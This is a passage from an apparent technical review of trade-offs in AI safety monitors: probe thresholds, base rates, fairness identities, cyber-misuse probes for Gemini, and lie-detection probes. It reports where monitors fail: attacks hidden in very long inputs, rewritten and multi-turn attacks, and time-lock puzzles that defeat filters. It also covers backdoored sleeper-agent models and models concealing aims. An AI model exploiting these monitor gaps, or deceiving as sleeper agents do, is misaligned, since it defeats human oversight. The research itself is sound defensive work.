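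*Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) describes an error tolerance that controls the trade-off between forgetting and retained ability. Its authors could not derive a formal relation between the tolerance and this trade-off, so users have to find a good value by trial and error.

A less obvious setting for probes is the penalty that developers place on large weights during training. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model. The penalty made the probe less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.067 without it and 0.251 with a strong one. They then took the activations for one person's name and replaced the part along the probe's direction with the corresponding part for another person. If the model used that direction, its prediction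 of the decade of birth should have moved towards the second person's. With the unpenalized probe, the error was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. With the penalized probe, it fell to 7.1.

The explanation lies in how training sets the weights. Along each main direction in which activations vary, the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activations and the birth year, σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. If λ is zero and the activations barely vary, the denominator is tiny, so even a faint chance correlation gets an enormous weight. The researchers measured reading error on the same names they used for training, which flatters the unpenalized probe. But they found the same pattern in a toy model for which they could list every possible input up to a fixed length, so chance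 in sampling cannot be the whole story.

A monitor's threshold links its accuracy to the amount of review it requires, and the strength of that link depends on how rare harm is. The monitor described earlier, which catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges in a million at a false-positive rate of 1%, raises 10,089 flags, of which 0.9% are correct. Staff review every flag, so they read about 112 exchanges for each harmful one they find. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% but catches only 70 harmful exchanges. Staff then read about 15 exchanges for each harmful one they find, but the monitor misses 20 more harmful exchanges. If harm were a hundred times as common, staff would read only about two exchanges for each harmful one they found at the original threshold.

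This problem already affects commercial products. *SITO* (2026) tests a service that labels harmful text. If 1% of messages are harmful, the service's measured error rates imply that only 18–36% of its flags would be correct in three categories, including bullying and social engineering. In three other categories, it flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English messages, but samples this small cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct.

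A threshold can also produce different false-positive rates on different kinds of traffic. Pramod and colleagues allowed monitors a 10% false-positive rate, then tested them on conversations in which the model refuses a harmful request. One group of monitors flagged 15–57% of these conversations before any evidence of harmful compliance appeared. These monitors still ranked conversations fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91, so the problem was mainly the threshold. An operator who wants to know about refused requests might not count these flags as errors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), by contrast, a probe set to a 5% false-positive rate flagged only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions. Developers therefore need to try different thresholds on traffic like their own.

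### Changes that are harmless one at a time

Two changes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. In this invented example, a probe trained on short English prompts meets longer texts and another language:

| Share of harmful cases caught | Short prompts | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 88% |
| Ukrainian | 87% | 52% |

Length alone lowers the probe's detection rate by two percentage points, and language alone lowers it by three. If these losses added up, the probe would catch 85% of harmful cases in long Ukrainian documents, but it catches 52%. The 33-point difference is the interaction between length and language. Experiments that change one condition at a time can't detect this interaction because they never test long Ukrainian documents. Detecting it requires testing all four combinations of length and language, which statisticians call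 a factorial design.

Testing every combination soon takes too many runs, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Testing a balanced selection can reduce the work. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) studied five published improvements to the training of small language models, running 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each. One improvement, an extra gate in the model's attention layers, clearly reduced prediction error when added alone, but its average benefit across the tested combinations was about zero. Running only half the combinations leaves some effects indistinguishable from others, so Sengupta cannot tell which other change cancels the gate's benefit. The largest improvements mostly did add up, so interactions don't justify assuming that every combination will perform worse than expected.

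Safety research has examples too. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) combines unlearning with compression, which reduces the computing resources needed to run a model. With one leading unlearning method, removing weights from the model first could make the unlearning much less effective. The order of the two steps mattered, and the pattern differed between methods. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) finds that which kind of traffic change is hardest to detect depends on the safety classifier in use. The size of that interaction is uncertain, since it accounts for 18.6% of the variation in the main analysis but only 2–3% when the researchers fill in the cases they had excluded.

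### A different winner for each measure

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a probe, and every version would catch exactly 80% of harmful cases on each of two large test sets. The actual test sets are small, so chance shifts each score, with a standard deviation of three points. The best score on either set will average about 85.6%. If the developer reports the best score on each set, the probe appears to reach nearly 86% on both. But the version that scores best on one set will average only 80% on the other, provided the chance errors are unrelated. A developer can test for this by choosing one version using separate data, freezing it, and measuring every property on that version.

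Public rankings of language models show how extensive selection can be. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta privately tested 27 variants on one popular ranking before it launched Llama 4. Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that similar variants inflate the best score less than independent ones do, because they tend to get the same questions right. In their illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. But selection is often not the main problem. On another ranking, 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models lacked statistical support even before Yang and Chen allowed for hidden variants.

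With probes, the variants are often layers. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains a probe at every layer and reports the best result on the test data. The paper acknowledges that this measures the strongest available signal, not how well a procedure for choosing layers would do. It recommends choosing the layer on a small separate set of examples and then keeping it fixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chooses the layer using only training data.

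The standard procedure for choosing a probe's layer can pick one that works poorly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), this procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two probes from earlier work, and both did little better than chance on most evaluations. The researchers chose later layers for their main results. Moving one probe from layer 5 to layer 36 raised its score on one evaluation from 0.505 to 0.956, but lowered it on another from 0.292 to zero.

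### A measurement that was wrong

Sometimes a property seems to disappear in a later test because the first test overstated it. Suppose 30% of a probe's test conversations also appear in its training data. The probe gets all of these right and 80% of the others, so its reported accuracy is 86%. A second team tests it on new conversations, finds 80%, and wrongly concludes that the probe transfers poorly, when its accuracy on unseen conversations was 80% all along. Repeating the original measurement on the same configuration, with the duplicates removed and preferably with independently written code, would show whether the first result was inflated.

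Sengupta found a fault of this kind before publishing. Some code let the model use information from the next token, which it was supposed to predict, so its error was impossibly low. The fault appeared only at certain model widths, so tests on narrower models had missed it. A measurement can also be numerically correct but describe the wrong thing. *Probing is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports on a probe trained to tell whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe scored highly, but it was detecting the wording of the prompt rather than the model's belief.

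It makes sense to check for wrong measurements and mismatched configurations first, because this takes much less work than redesigning a safeguard to overcome a trade-off that may not exist.

### Conflicts that follow from arithmetic

With all five causes, a better configuration might still exist. A proof can rule this out by covering every possible configuration. The best-known proofs of this kind come from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

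*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be correct, and that any tool with equally reliable labels would have much the same problem. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of people who reoffend, and let PPV be the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates.

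Among N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. It wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of the others. Since a share PPV of all flags is right and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, the number of wrong flags equals the number of right flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV:

(1 − p)N × FPR = pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

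Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of a tool's flags are right (PPV = 0.8) and it misses 20% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.2). If half of the first group reoffends, the false-positive rate for that group is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If a fifth of the second group reoffends, the rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. People who will not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, and no redesign can change that without changing the PPV, FNR or base rates. In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

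Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions on scores that estimate probabilities. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. The average score of those who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who don't. A method can meet all three conditions only if it can predict every outcome perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

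The identity holds for monitors too, because it depends only on counts of cases. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate cannot be right in half its flags. In a million exchanges, it would catch at most 100 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. To catch 90 of the 100 and be right half the time, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. A vendor also cannot promise two customers the same FPR, FNR and PPV if harm is more common among one customer's users, unless the monitor raises no false alarms.

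### Robustness and accuracy in image classifiers

Researchers once suspected a similar conflict in image recognition, between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness, meaning accuracy on images that an attacker has slightly altered. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the conflict exists for one artificial kind of data. In this data, one feature matches the correct label 95% of the time and is hard to alter. Many other features each predict the label weakly. Together they identify it almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse them all with small changes. A classifier that is 99% accurate has to rely on these weak features, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers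 and found that more accurate ones were generally less robust.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images differ from the artificial data. In four standard datasets, setting aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, they found that images from different classes were at least three times as far apart as the usual attacks could move them. Such an attack moves an image less than halfway to the nearest image of another class, so a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class would be right with or without the attack. Yang and colleagues attributed the conflict seen in practice to training methods.

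This reply shows that the conflict need not arise on these datasets. However, the distances cover only the images in the datasets, not every image a classifier might be given, and proving that a good classifier exists does not provide a way to train it. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem remains correct for data like theirs. Before relying on a proof of incompatibility, a developer has to check that its assumptions fit the case at hand.

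### Which kind of conflict safety techniques face

Apart from the arithmetic of rare harms, the proofs about safety techniques are so far limited in scope. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that read prompts and run much faster than the model they protect. It proves that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there are models that no such filter can protect. A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The model can do that computation and follow harmful instructions hidden in the puzzle, but the faster filter cannot tell the puzzle from an innocent prompt.

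The theorem rules out a guarantee that an external filter using little compute will work for every model. It does not show that such filters fail on any particular commercial model, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may be contrived. Their broader conclusion, that external filters cannot make AI safe, goes further than the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover probes, because the filters it considers have no access to the model's internals.

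There is a more direct result for unlearning in image generators. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied the removal of a concept such as "horse" while preserving its neighbours, such as "donkey". Their bound is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces a horse, κ is the share of the horse's region of activations that overlaps with other concepts, and L measures how sharply the images respond to changes in activations. Under the bound, the disturbance to other concepts, γ, is at least as large as the right-hand side. With no overlap, κ is zero and the conflict disappears.

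None of the 13 methods Wang and colleagues tested achieved both strong removal and strong preservation. STEREO removed its targets almost completely but scored only 18 out of 100 for preserving neighbours. Another method scored 85 for preservation, but prompts that hinted at the target still produced it 24.5% of the time. STEREO's damage also grew with the overlap, as the theorem suggests. The proof assumes that small changes in activations have limited effects on the images, and that removing a concept requires shifting its activations by some minimum amount. Wang and colleagues estimated L by varying prompts on the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the edited one, so their results are only an indirect check of the theorem. The same numbers may not apply to dangerous knowledge in language models, though related subjects such as vaccine research and pathogen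 design may well overlap.

Other conflicts are specific to one method. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers trained monitors to recognize indirectly worded harmful requests, which increased false alarms on harmless text. Adding difficult harmless examples from an existing benchmark undid all the gains on outside tests. A different set of harmless examples, combined with a change to the training objective, halved the remaining false alarms without that loss. The first attempt alone might have suggested that catching these requests was incompatible with avoiding false alarms.

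Until someone proves that two properties conflict in every usable configuration, or finds one configuration that has both, researchers can learn from how the best available trade-off changes over time. A real barrier becomes more likely if very different methods keep stopping at the same limit, and less likely if each new method gets further. If a results table has no result for a combination, that is not evidence either way, and an operator should treat the combination as untested.

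## Accuracy, cost and long inputs in probes for harmful requests

The results table in Kramár and colleagues' paper on probes for Gemini gives nine error rates for each of 16 classifiers, and each probe keeps the same weights and threshold on all nine tests. Readers can therefore check whether a single classifier does well on several tests at once, and see how misleading it would be to combine the best figures from each test.

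### Detecting requests for cyberattacks

The classifiers flag requests for help with a cyberattack in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. These requests are hard to identify because a security engineer and a criminal may ask for nearly the same code. Kramár and colleagues compared 13 probes with three Gemini models prompted to act as text monitors.

Four of the nine test sets contain only harmless inputs and are used to measure false positives. The four sets are ordinary short coding requests, short questions about legitimate security work, conversations about security that never turn malicious, and long inputs that contain a coding request alongside whole code repositories. The long inputs average more than 900,000 tokens, about as much text as several long novels.

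The other five sets contain attacks and are used to measure the share that a classifier misses. They cover short requests, requests inside long stretches of code, conversations that become malicious over several turns, short requests altered with known jailbreaks, and requests that another language model has rewritten to get past the monitor.

The paper lists 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers trained all but one of the probes without long inputs and chose the thresholds using short prompts. The long test sets therefore measure transfer from short to long inputs as well as accuracy.

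### From token scores to one verdict

For a prompt of n tokens, a probe receives n lists of activations and has to reduce them to a single number. In most of these designs, a small neural network compresses each token's activations, and the probe then computes a score s for each token. The designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores.

A mean probe takes the plain average:

mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

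An attention probe also computes a positive weight a for each token, which determines how much that token counts:

attention score = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Training adjusts both the scores and the weights, so the probe can learn to give more weight to suspicious passages. The probe usually has several heads, each with its own scores and weights, and adds up their results.

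MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the averaging. Each head takes its single highest token score, and the probe adds these maxima together:

MultiMax score = (highest score in head 1) + … + (highest score in head H)

As a compromise, a rolling-window probe computes the attention average separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

An invented example with one head shows how length affects each rule. An attack consists of ten consecutive tokens that score 4 each, harmless tokens score −1 each, and the probe flags any result above 0. Attention gives each attack token 400 times the weight of a harmless one. The first input, the short attack, contains the attack and ten harmless tokens. The second, the long attack, contains the same attack and 99,990 harmless tokens. The third contains no attack, but one of its 100,000 tokens happens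 to score 4, with the same attention weight as its neighbours.

| Rule | Short attack | Long attack | Long harmless input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 4.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| MultiMax | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rolling window | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

The mean probe misses the long attack because the harmless text outweighs it in the average. With attention, the same failure just takes more harmless text. The attack adds 10 × 400 × 4 = 16,000 to the numerator, so 16,000 harmless tokens at −1 are enough to cancel it.

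MultiMax avoids this dilution because harmless tokens cannot pull a maximum down. But each token adds another chance of a false alarm. If every harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and about 59% of those with 900,000.

In the rolling-window probe, nine ordinary neighbours outweigh the stray token, while the attack fills a whole window. This example favours the design, because the probe would still raise a false alarm if several neighbouring tokens scored highly, or if the stray token received most of the attention weight in its window.

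Kramár and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. The mean probe missed 99.13% of long attacks and flagged 0.5% of long harmless inputs. The plain attention probe missed 87.88% and flagged 0.0%. One passage in the paper describes the attention probe as flagging too many long inputs, but the table shows it flagging too few. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed 0.0% of the attacks but flagged 82.14% of the harmless inputs. With the default ten heads, a MultiMax probe flagged only 7.76%, but the number of heads may not explain all of the difference, because results for this family varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

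Each pair of figures also comes from a single threshold. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long inputs, so a lower threshold for those inputs might have caught more attacks with an acceptable number of false alarms, though the paper does not test this.

All these designs take little compute to run. An attention probe can keep running totals of the numerator and denominator of its fraction and add one term to each when a token arrives, so it doesn't have to go back over the whole prompt. Its computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

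### The best figure in each column

Two of the 13 probes came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and Kramár and colleagues evaluated one from early in the search and one from the end. The next table lists the lowest error rate among the 16 classifiers on each test set, beside the results of the rolling-window probe the researchers selected for further experiments.

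| Test set | Lowest error | Classifier that achieved it | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.1% | Final AlphaEvolve probe | 0.7% |
| Short security questions flagged | 4.70% | Ten-head MultiMax | 6.71% |
| Long harmless inputs flagged | 0.0% | Plain attention | 1.23% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 1.64% | Early AlphaEvolve probe | 11.48% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.12% | Rolling-window training, MultiMax rule in use | 8.58% |
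| Long attacks missed | 0.0% | Three MultiMax variants | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 2.70% | Attention training, MultiMax rule in use | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 0.8% | Attention training, MultiMax rule in use | 2.41% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 3.94% | Attention training, MultiMax rule in use | 42.46% |

The "lowest error" column combines results from at least six classifiers, and no single classifier in the study achieved all of them. Someone who read the column as a description of "Gemini probes" would wrongly expect one monitor to flag almost no ordinary traffic, miss no long attacks and catch about 96% of rewritten attacks.

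The probe with attention training and the MultiMax rule has the lowest miss rate, alone or tied, on four of the five attack sets, but its overall error is the second worst of the 16. It flags 43.97% of long harmless inputs and 70.49% of harmless security conversations, so it catches many attacks partly because it flags so many inputs, harmful or not.

It is more useful to check the same data against several requirements at once. Suppose an operator will accept false alarms on at most 2% of ordinary prompts, short or long, and will accept missing at most 5% of long attacks. Four classifiers meet all these limits: the selected probe, its variant with the MultiMax rule, the final AlphaEvolve probe, and an attention probe trained on long inputs. If the operator also insists on missing no more than 20% of multi-turn attacks, none of the 16 classifiers qualifies. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest,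 missing 13.51% of multi-turn attacks but 6.06% of long ones. It would qualify if the limit on long attacks were raised from 5% to 7%, but the operator would have to run a second language model on every prompt.

### What the overall score conceals

Kramár and colleagues rank the classifiers by a weighted average of the nine error rates, which they call the test error. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions and conversations 2. They choose each probe's threshold using the same weights on separate validation data.

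Weighting ordinary false alarms so heavily makes sense when nearly all traffic is harmless. But a weighted average lets slightly better results on some tests offset a very bad result on another. The plain attention probe has a test error of 3.53%, lower than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language-model monitors. An operator who saw only that figure would not know that the probe misses nearly nine in ten long attacks. The early AlphaEvolve probe has an even lower error, 2.87%, although it misses 42.28% of the known jailbreaks.

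The paper's appendix has a starker case from an earlier stage, when Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which also led to different thresholds. Under that scheme, the attention probe had a test error of 0.94% but missed 92.21% of long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest of the three monitors, had the same test error but missed only 13.42% of the long attacks. The researchers abandoned the earlier weights because they produced very high miss rates.

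Averages are especially misleading when the errors involve attacks, because the weight given to each kind of attack is in effect a prediction of how often it will occur, and attackers can change that frequency. If long inputs get past a monitor, people who discover this will send long inputs, and the monitor's average over nine test sets will be a poor guide to how many of their attacks it catches.

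### What a probe trained on short prompts achieved

The conflict over long inputs turned out to be avoidable. The selected rolling-window probe was trained only on short data, yet it missed just 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless inputs. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, and its test error was 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. These results all come from one configuration, so they are evidence that a single probe can combine low running cost, few false alarms on ordinary traffic and good detection in very long inputs.

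The alternative was to train on long inputs. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks, flagged 1.17% of long harmless inputs and had a slightly lower test error of 2.38%. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of the specialized chips, and the software has to keep moving data in and out. This does not add to the cost of each conversation, so a probe may be cheap to run but expensive to train. The training cost matters most to a company that retrains its probes for every new model or tries thousands of designs, as AlphaEvolve did.

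The final AlphaEvolve probe was also trained on short inputs and had a test error of 2.53%. Its success on long inputs is less independent evidence that it generalizes from short ones, because the search selected designs using some long-input data.

The selected probe still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of rewritten attacks, compared with 13.51% and 20.65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The small number of multi-turn attacks in the training data may explain part of the gap on those attacks. Switching to the MultiMax rule at run time lowered the probe's miss rates to 22.01% and 22.97%, and its test error to 2.50%. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless preferred the original rule because MultiMax's error bars were much wider. They also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

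The error bars are wide for most of the leading classifiers. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They then resampled those runs to estimate how often one design would beat another if the process were repeated. The selected design beat plain attention more than 99.6% of the time, but the final AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time. The improvement over older designs is therefore reliable, but the ranking of the best few could easily be due to chance.

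Comparisons between probes and language models are less certain than the error bars suggest. The probes' bars show how much the result would vary with another 100 starting points. They leave out how much it would vary with another sample of test prompts, which is what the language models' bars measure and is substantial for the smaller test sets. Kramár and colleagues removed 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the short training data. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 attacks, of which the selected probe would have missed seven. The 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would then run from about 1.5% to 6.1%, so the probe may or may not meet a 5% requirement. There seem to be only 61 harmless security conversations, so misclassifying one more would raise the false-positive rate by 1.6 percentage points.

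Google has since deployed probes for cyberattack requests in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment. The deployment is strong evidence that probes are practical to run at scale, but it does not show that the deployed probe has the error rates in the table, because the paper does not identify the deployed configuration or report how it performs on real traffic.

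### Whether the same design wins elsewhere

The rolling-window probe's advantage depends on the test. When Kramár and colleagues tried their designs on public datasets with an open Google model, Gemma 2 9B, the plain attention probe did as well as any other design, with a median AUROC of 0.983. The training and test data came from the same source, so input length did not change suddenly between them.

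The ranking of methods for combining tokens can reverse on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares these methods on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for taking the maximum and 0.853 for the mean. An operator who chose the maximum because it had worked on million-token inputs would have lost considerable accuracy on these texts.

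Probes that use attention or maxima do not withstand every change in the input either. *Latent Undertow* (2026) studied how typing errors affect probes. Designs that combine many token positions lost at most half a percentage point when the errors were in one place, but when errors were spread through the text, even the designs based on attention and maxima lost about 3.8 points.

A more recent probe was tested on a wider set of properties together. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by researchers at the AI developer Reflection AI, describes a probe for the company's model Beam. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, so it can judge the model's replies as well as the user's requests. The researchers labelled more than a million passages in conversations that sometimes exceeded 200,000 tokens, and trained the probe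 to find the harmful passages.

They then kept the probe's thresholds fixed across several tests. In new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. On isolated requests, which were unlike its training data, it caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones. The same thresholds produced the 0.56% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier for coding sessions, some of which exceeded a million tokens. When the researchers replayed recorded jailbreaks, the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, although the attackers had received no feedback from the probe and so could not adapt to it.

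Performance on long inputs remains the least certain of these properties. Detection declined as conversations grew, and only 29 of the conversations used to measure this went beyond 128,000 tokens. The probe avoided false alarms in the million-token sessions, but those sessions were all harmless, so they don't test whether it can detect an attack in an input that long. The plain attention probe for Gemini also avoided false alarms on long inputs, and it missed most of the attacks.

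The probe's overhead depended on where it ran. With 64 simultaneous users, running it on one of the four chips that served the model cut total output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. But the operator then pays for five chips instead of four, so output per chip falls by about 20%.

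### The same probe under different serving settings

Serving settings, such as batch size, can also change a probe's verdicts. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, if every sum is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two fours first and then adding their sum to 1,000 gives 1,010. Operators process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can alter the order of addition. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times of day.

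*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measures the effect on 768 probes trained on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe on activations produced with a batch size of four and one number format, then tested it with batches of up to 16 and, where possible, three number formats. The tasks were recognizing spam and telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

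Probes that read only the prompt were almost unaffected. About one in 1,300 individual verdicts (0.076%) changed between pairs of runs with different settings, and no probe's accuracy changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

Verdicts on generated text were much less stable. A language model often has two candidates for the next token with nearly equal probabilities, and a rounding difference can decide between them. Everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size made the text of two runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Across all the changes of setting, verdicts at that token differed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and 0.15% of cases where it had not. Rounding therefore rarely changed a verdict unless it also changed the text.

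At the twentieth token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average because new errors and new corrections largely cancelled out. A team that checked only accuracy after changing its servers would miss most of these changes.

A monitor of harmful content may be right to give different verdicts on two replies to the same prompt, since one may contain dangerous instructions that the other leaves out. A test of one reply under one set of serving conditions therefore may not predict the verdict when the same prompt arrives under another. Reflection AI's probe is exposed to this variation because it reads the model's replies as well as the prompts, while the Gemini probes in Kramár and colleagues' study are less exposed because they read only prompts.

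Khatri's figures may understate the problem for real monitors. Large services use bigger batches, and requests about cyberattacks are harder to classify than spam, so more of them are likely to fall near the threshold. In the 16-bit format float16, many of Gemma 3 4B's activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and Khatri had to discard those runs. When the models used 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. Khatri recommends that operators whose probes read generated text either use software that gives the same results at any batch size or measure how often their own verdicts change.

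## Accuracy and transfer in probes for lying

Lies are harder to label than requests for help with a cyberattack, which a person can usually recognize from the prompt. The same sentence may be a lie from one model and an honest statement from another. Most researchers in this area count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, so they need evidence about the model's beliefs as well as its words.

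### Two early successes

In 2024 Anthropic published probes for "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave only after a trigger. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers ran two short texts through the model, each containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the final activations for the "yes" text from those for the "no" text to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. The scores separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or dates.

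The same direction was therefore highly accurate and transferred in one way, from a yes-or-no question to coding prompts. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, but the researchers computed a new direction from each model's activations, so they did not show that a probe built for one model works on another.

The task may have been unusually easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. The coming misbehaviour was one of the most prominent features in the activations, and the researchers suspected that this was partly due to the training that planted it. They left open whether deception would be as easy to detect in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

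In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe, called the Apollo probe in later papers, on instruction pairs. Each pair contained the same unfinished statement, such as "The blue whale is the", once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a deceptive one. The statement stopped before it became true or false, so the probe had to learn the difference the instruction made. The team reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%.

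### A threshold computed from the wrong scores

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the Apollo probe at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They matched its published performance only when they copied an apparent error in the released code.

The probe scores every token in a response and averages the scores. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold should be set so that 1% of harmless responses have an average score above it. The code instead set it so that 1% of the individual token scores in those responses were above it.

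An invented example shows how this can make the threshold too low. Among 1,000 harmless responses, 950 have 200 tokens that each score 1, and 50 have ten tokens that each score 3. The short responses contribute only 500 of the 190,500 tokens, or 0.26%, so a threshold just above 1 seems to meet a 1% limit on false positives. But it flags all 50 short responses, which are 5% of the total. To flag at most 1% of the responses, the threshold has to be at least 3, and it would then miss a lie with an average score of 2.

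With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in a role-playing test, down from 96%. The 96% and the 1% had in effect come from two different configurations. The correction did not change the probe's weights or its ranking of responses, so its AUROC would not have revealed the mistake.

### How to know that a model is lying

Researchers can fairly easily collect lies that a model tells on instruction. They ask a factual question neutrally, keep it if the model answers correctly, and then tell the model to lie about it. Even then, a false answer may not be a lie if the model sincerely adopts the belief of a character it is playing.

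The more worrying case is a capable model that conceals an aim it acquired in training. Researchers lack real examples, so they use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. But a model organism may deny its flaw because it has come to believe the denial or has learned to produce it as a reflex, in which case it isn't lying.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms with downloadable weights, and for most they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One earlier organism, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user in 23% of test cases. Many organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two newer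 Qwen models from Alibaba.

This makes test results hard to interpret. If a probe misses a supposed lie, the probe may have failed, or there may have been no lie to find. If it flags one, it may be responding to something else that the training changed.

A fair test of whether a probe transfers needs examples of models saying the opposite of what they believe. Confirming that a model is doing this already requires a way to detect lies, so researchers can include only lies that some existing method exposes. This leaves out the most deeply hidden lies, which matter most for safety.

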